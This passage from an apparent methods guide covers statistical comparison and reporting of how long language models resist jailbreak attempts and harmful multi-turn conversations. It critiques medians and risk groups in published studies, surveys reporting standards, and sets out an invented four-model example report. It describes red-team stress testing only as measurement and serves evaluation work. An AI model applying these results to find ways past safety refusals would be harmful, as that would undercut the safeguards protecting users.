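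In another of Socart's examples, Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, and both find that a rival does better on three datasets. Ann publishes what she found and vaguely presents it as what she had expected. Bob keeps trying datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins. Socart argues that Ann's small dishonesty does less harm than Bob's search, and that forbidding such dishonesty may encourage such searches. But with a registered plan, Ann can avoid both by reporting that her prediction failed and labelling the new finding exploratory, as Zeny suggests.

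Socart also doubts that registration would reduce the bias towards positive results. Researchers could look at their data first and register only the hypotheses that seem to work, or make only predictions that are almost sure to succeed. Zeny's answer to the first problem is to register before collecting the data. Socart objects that this allows only one registered study per dataset, but Zeny welcomes that limit, arguing that the field relies too much on old benchmarks. This is a reason to write new prompts when comparing models. On the second problem, the three evaluations above all published predictions that failed. However, the researchers chose to register, so they may be unusually willing to report failures.

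The complaints about speed and paperwork apply more to some kinds of registration than to others. Socart points out that experiments on language models are quick, while reviewing plans takes time from the same people who do the research. Zeny replies that experiments are becoming more expensive and that early advice can prevent wasted ones. A time-stamped plan without reviewers avoids most of this delay. Hofman and colleagues' form has 14 questions, and their students filled it in and trained a model within a 90-minute session, although with prepared data. Socart's warning that forms tend to grow is harder to dismiss. He says that if nobody enforces the rules, longer forms will mostly slow down the few researchers who are honest.

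A plan can also be too vague to restrict the analysis. *Ensuring the Quality and Specificity of Preregistrations* (Bakker and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 plans written on a form with detailed questions to 53 written in a freer format. The detailed form left researchers less room to choose an analysis later, but neither format removed that freedom completely. Registering the analysis code leaves even less room. One of Hofman and colleagues' students objected that a researcher could deviate even from a precise plan without anyone noticing, and the audits in psychology and medicine show that this happens often. Reviewers can reduce the problem only if they read the plan alongside the paper.

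Machine learning researchers already have a safeguard, the *held-out test set*, which is data set aside to be used only once, to measure a finished model. A model that merely fits noise will do badly on this data. Hofman and colleagues argue that registration is still useful because researchers sometimes use the test set more than once, as three of their own students would have done. A good score on the test set also doesn't show whether someone chose the question because it gave a flattering answer. For example, the model that predicts whether a post will get ten reposts would score close to 100% on new posts too.

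They concede that registration adds less when a standard benchmark already fixes the question and the measure, or when new data arrive daily and soon reveal a bad model. A comparison of times to failure usually has neither advantage. Fresh prompts can serve as a test set, but the evaluator still chooses the judge, the horizon and the statistical test.

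## Reporting the comparison so that others can check it

The choice of judge, horizon and statistical test can change which model looks more robust, so a report has to give readers enough information to check all three. Two of the time-to-failure papers contain mistakes that readers can find without extra data, because other figures in the same paper contradict them.

### A median that the curve never reached

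Topol's summary table gives Llama 3.2 a "median time-to-jailbreak" of 2 attempts. The median is the number of attempts at which the survival curve falls to 0.5, but the same row lists survival as 0.92 after five attempts and 0.90 after ten. The correct entry is "not reached" or "later than 10".

The figure of 2 appears to be the median of only the six prompts that broke the model, ignoring the 54 that didn't. This is clearest in the rows with a single failure. For example, only one of the 20 prompts about illegal activities broke Llama 3.2, so the median of 3 in the table can only be the time of that one failure.

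Ten of the eleven medians in the table conflict with the survival figures beside them. In eight of those rows, the survival curve never falls to 0.5. In the other two, for Phi-3 Mini on all prompts and on General Harm, the curve reaches 0.5 between attempts 6 and 10, but the table lists the median as 2. According to the table's note, a dash replaces the median wherever more than half the prompts are censored. All eight rows meet that condition, but the only dash is for Qwen 3 on General Harm, where it had no failures.

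These medians can mislead a reader who wants to rank the models. Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Mini have the same overall median, 2, although one failed on 10% of prompts and the other on 52%. Qwen 3 failed on three misinformation prompts and Llama 3.2 on only one, yet Qwen 3 looks slightly more robust on these prompts because its median is 8 and Llama 3.2's is 7, which is the time of its single failure.

The log-rank tests use all the prompts, so the mistake doesn't affect them. RMST would have been a better summary for the table, because it can be calculated even when the median can't. Over ten attempts, it is about 9.3 for Llama 3.2 (using the reconstructed failure times) and between 6 and 7 for Phi-3 Mini.

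### A risk group with two definitions

Li and colleagues define their "high-risk" conversations by cumulative drift, even though they consider such drift protective. Their table suggests that they grouped conversations by predicted risk instead. The medians in the text, 4.2 turns for the high-risk group and at least 7.8 for the low-risk group, match the table's row for the basic Cox regression, so the predictions probably came from that model. A sentence defining the groups would have prevented the confusion.

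Li and colleagues count time in whole turns, so a Kaplan-Meier median would normally be a whole number, and a median not reached within eight turns would be "8+" instead of "7.8+". The reported medians must come from some other calculation, such as an average or an interpolation, and readers need to know which.

The paper also omits counts needed to understand its test of a warning system, which raised an alert before 76% of failures. The dataset has 36,951 turns, and a conversation has at most nine, including the original question, so there must be more than 4,100 conversations. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of these for testing, which should be over 800, but the results cover only 140. That is exactly a fifth of the 700 questions, so the test may have used one conversation per question. Readers could check this if the paper gave the number of conversations for each model.

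### What a reader can find with each item

| What to report | What a reader can find with it |
|---|---|
| Survival curves with confidence bands, and the number of runs at risk below them | Curves that cross, medians that no curve reached, and late gaps that only a few runs support |
| Failures, lost runs and completed runs for each model | Too few failures for a conclusion, or one model losing more runs than the other |
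| RMST difference or hazard ratio, with its interval | A significant difference too small to matter, or a non-significant one that could still be large |
| Every test, with raw and adjusted p-values and the family | Comparisons that the correction ignored |
| The judge's false alarms and misses for each model | A difference that the judge created |
| Deviations from the plan, with dates and reasons | Choices made after the outcomes were known |
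| Data for every run | Whether another test or definition of failure changes the result |

Readers need raw p-values as well as adjusted ones, so that they can apply a different correction or choose a different family of tests. Adjusted p-values alone can also hide large differences in evidence. In *evalci*, five of the eight pairs of neighbouring models have the same adjusted p-value, 0.0036, although the gap between the two models ranges from 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points. With 36 tests and 10,000 shuffles, the smallest adjusted p-value Holm's procedure can give is 36/10,001, or about 0.0036, so the number of shuffles probably kept these values from being lower. A report that uses shuffling should state how many shuffles it ran.

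Reporting every test includes reporting the ones that the evaluators abandoned. Mandujano Reyes reports that his first statistical model grouped the questions by subject but did not account for all six language models having answered the same questions. Correcting this reduced the standard error for a difference between two models from 0.0157 to 0.0130. Because he gives both figures and the reason for the change, readers can judge whether he switched to get a better result. He also recommends reporting the simple analysis next to the correct one whenever possible, which is useful as long as the report makes clear which is the main analysis.

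The format that *evalci* uses is a good start for run-level data. It has one row per question and model, with the score and, if needed, the category and repetition number. A time-to-failure study needs two columns instead of the score, one for the last attempt observed and one for whether the model failed on that attempt. It should also record why each run ended and the judge's verdict on every answer. If Topol's study had such a file, readers would not have to reconstruct when the four General Harm failures happened. If the answers are too dangerous to publish, evaluators can release this table and show the transcripts only to approved researchers.

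### What existing standards ask for

Many papers don't report any uncertainty. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 227 papers that use a language model as a judge to compare AI systems. Among the papers to which each question applied, about 46% reported uncertainty and about 20% reported replication. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched hand checks about 88% of the time. If it was equally likely to misclassify a yes as a no, the true rates would be about 45% and 10%, so the second figure is much less certain. *evalci* cites a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues, which found that researchers in language processing routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests.

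NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with every paper, and Recht (2025) compares its older versions in *Standard error of what now*. In 2021 NeurIPS asked "Did you report error bars", for example across repeated runs with different random seeds. By 2023 it also accepted "other information about the statistical significance". Since 2024 it has asked whether the error bars are suitable and correctly defined. Recht finds the 2021 question reasonable, because methods that rely on chance can give unstable results, but he objects to the statistical rules that followed.

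Authors must complete the checklist, but it doesn't require good statistics. They may answer "no" to the statistics question if they give a reason, such as the cost of extra runs. A "yes" can also mean little, for instance if the error bars come only from repeated runs of the same prompts. The question doesn't cover the number of comparisons. Papers have room to report the comparisons, because the nine-page limit for NeurIPS 2026 excludes appendices, where a table of 36 p-values would fit easily.

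In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also covers uncertainty and properly qualified claims, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

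The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and ask for several runs of each task. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. They also point out that NIST's risk framework already defines reliability as performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A survival curve estimates the probability of doing so.

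A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and recommends a regression that estimates how much questions vary in difficulty. Its examples compare the accuracy of 22 models on three benchmarks. The method could also be applied to times to failure, because discrete-time hazard regression is also a logistic regression and an analyst can add a similar difficulty term for each prompt.

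Governments have also published joint guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgements and to record every change they make to prompts and scoring rules. It doesn't cover the interpretation of results or attacks on a model's safeguards, including automated refusal tests, so most comparisons of how long models resist harmful requests fall outside it. The guidance notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. An evaluator could meet these validity and reproducibility requirements with many different analyses.

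Another checklist, REFORMS (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), is voluntary and meant for scientists who use machine learning in their research. Researchers who follow it report uncertainty estimates and explain how they calculated them. Evaluators who follow *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, specify the analysis and then register the plan in a time-stamped repository.

The standards that deal directly with survival data come from medicine. Under CONSORT 2025, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, reports should include the registration, the size of each main effect with its confidence interval, and any changes to the plan. Many medical journals require authors to follow it. The KMunicate proposals (Morris and colleagues, 2019) recommend adding confidence bands to the survival plot and a table beneath it showing how many patients at each time remain at risk, have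 dropped out or have had the event. AI evaluators could adopt both standards with hardly any changes.

### A model report for four models

Suppose the evaluators carry out the registered plan for M1 to M4, with 200 scripts of ten turns each, and get these invented results:

| Model | After turn 5: failed / lost / still running | After turn 10: failed / lost / completed | RMST over ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
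| M1 | 55 / 1 / 144 | 90 / 2 / 108 | 7.5 |
| M2 | 47 / 3 / 150 | 78 / 4 / 118 | 7.9 |
| M3 | 40 / 2 / 158 | 66 / 3 / 131 | 8.2 |
| M4 | 24 / 1 / 175 | 44 / 1 / 155 | 8.9 |

The three numbers in each cell add up to 200, so a reader can see that no conversation is missing. A second table lists all six planned tests, including those that found nothing:

| Pair | Scripts on which each model failed first | Raw p-value | Holm-adjusted p-value |
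|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M4 | 82, 28 | <0.0001 | <0.001 |
| M2, M4 | 70, 30 | <0.0001 | <0.001 |
| M3, M4 | 55, 29 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| M1, M3 | 72, 46 | 0.021 | 0.064 |
| M2, M3 | 58, 44 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| M1, M2 | 62, 50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The main result could then read:

> M4 lasted longer than M3, as we predicted. Within ten turns, M3 failed on 66 of 200 scripts and M4 on 44. M3 failed first on 55 scripts and M4 on 29 (exact log-rank test stratified by script, p = 0.006, or 0.025 after Holm's correction for all six pairs). Over ten turns, M4 went 0.7 turns longer without failure on average (95% interval 0.2 to 1.2). Technical errors ended three M3 conversations and one M4 conversation early. If the M4 conversation had failed at its next turn, the adjusted p-value would be 0.036. One of our four departures from the plan could affect this result. We used no system prompt and only fixed scripts,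 so we don't know how the models compare against an attacker who adapts to their answers.

*evalci* produces a similar sentence for accuracy scores that gives the difference, its interval, the p-value and the number of questions. For times to failure, the sentence should also give the horizon and the number of failures.

The report needs an interval for the difference between models as well as for each model, because the survival plot for these models could mislead someone who only checks whether the bands overlap. After ten turns, estimated survival is 0.67 for M3 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.74) and 0.78 for M4 (0.72 to 0.84). These intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference of 0.11 is 0.02 to 0.20, which excludes zero.

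Like the table in *IatroBench*, the deviation table sets the plan beside what happened. It also records when the evaluators made each decision and how much it matters:

| Plan | What we did | Reason and timing | Effect on M3 against M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all conversations from 2 to 6 November | Ran M1's last 31 on 9 November | Provider outage, before anyone labelled an answer | None |
| Temperature 1 | Ran 20 M2 conversations at 0.7, then repeated them at 1 | Configuration error, found before labelling | None. Both sets are in the data. |
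| A third reader settles disagreements | The first two readers settled two by discussion, calling M3's answer a failure and M4's harmless | Third reader unavailable. The readers didn't know which model wrote which answer. | Reversing both decisions raises the adjusted p-value from 0.025 to 0.048 |
| RMST over ten turns | Added RMST over five turns | A reviewer asked for it after seeing the results | None. We label it exploratory. |

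The third row deserves the most attention because the result only just holds, and a reader may want to see those two answers. Nobody would have known to ask for them if the table had listed only "minor changes to the labelling procedure".

### Questions to ask about a published claim

A reader who sees a claim that one model is more robust than another can work through these questions in order. The early ones are about the measurement itself, and if the answers are bad, no statistical test can make up for them.

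1. What counts as a failure? If a curt refusal counts, the claim is about helpfulness as well as safety.
2. Did both models get the same prompts, settings and horizon? Look for filters that removed different prompts for each model.
3. How often does the judge wrongly flag a safe answer from each model? Small error rates add up over repeated attempts.
4. How many failures did the two models have between them? With 20, a study has 80% power only if one model's hazard is about 3.5 times the other's.
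5. Why did some runs end early, and did one model lose more of them? If so, see whether the claim holds when the lost runs go against the apparently stronger model.
6. Do the survival curves cross? If they do, the better model may depend on how long an attacker keeps trying.
7. How large is the difference, and how wide is its interval?
8. How many comparisons could have led to a claim like this one? Count the models, prompt categories, horizons and judges, then check which of them the correction covers.
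9. Is there a plan dated before the outcomes, and does the paper follow it? Open the registration and compare the main test, the horizon and the number of prompts.
10. Can you reproduce the main p-value from the published data? If there are no data for individual runs, at least check that the medians, failure rates and survival figures agree with each other.
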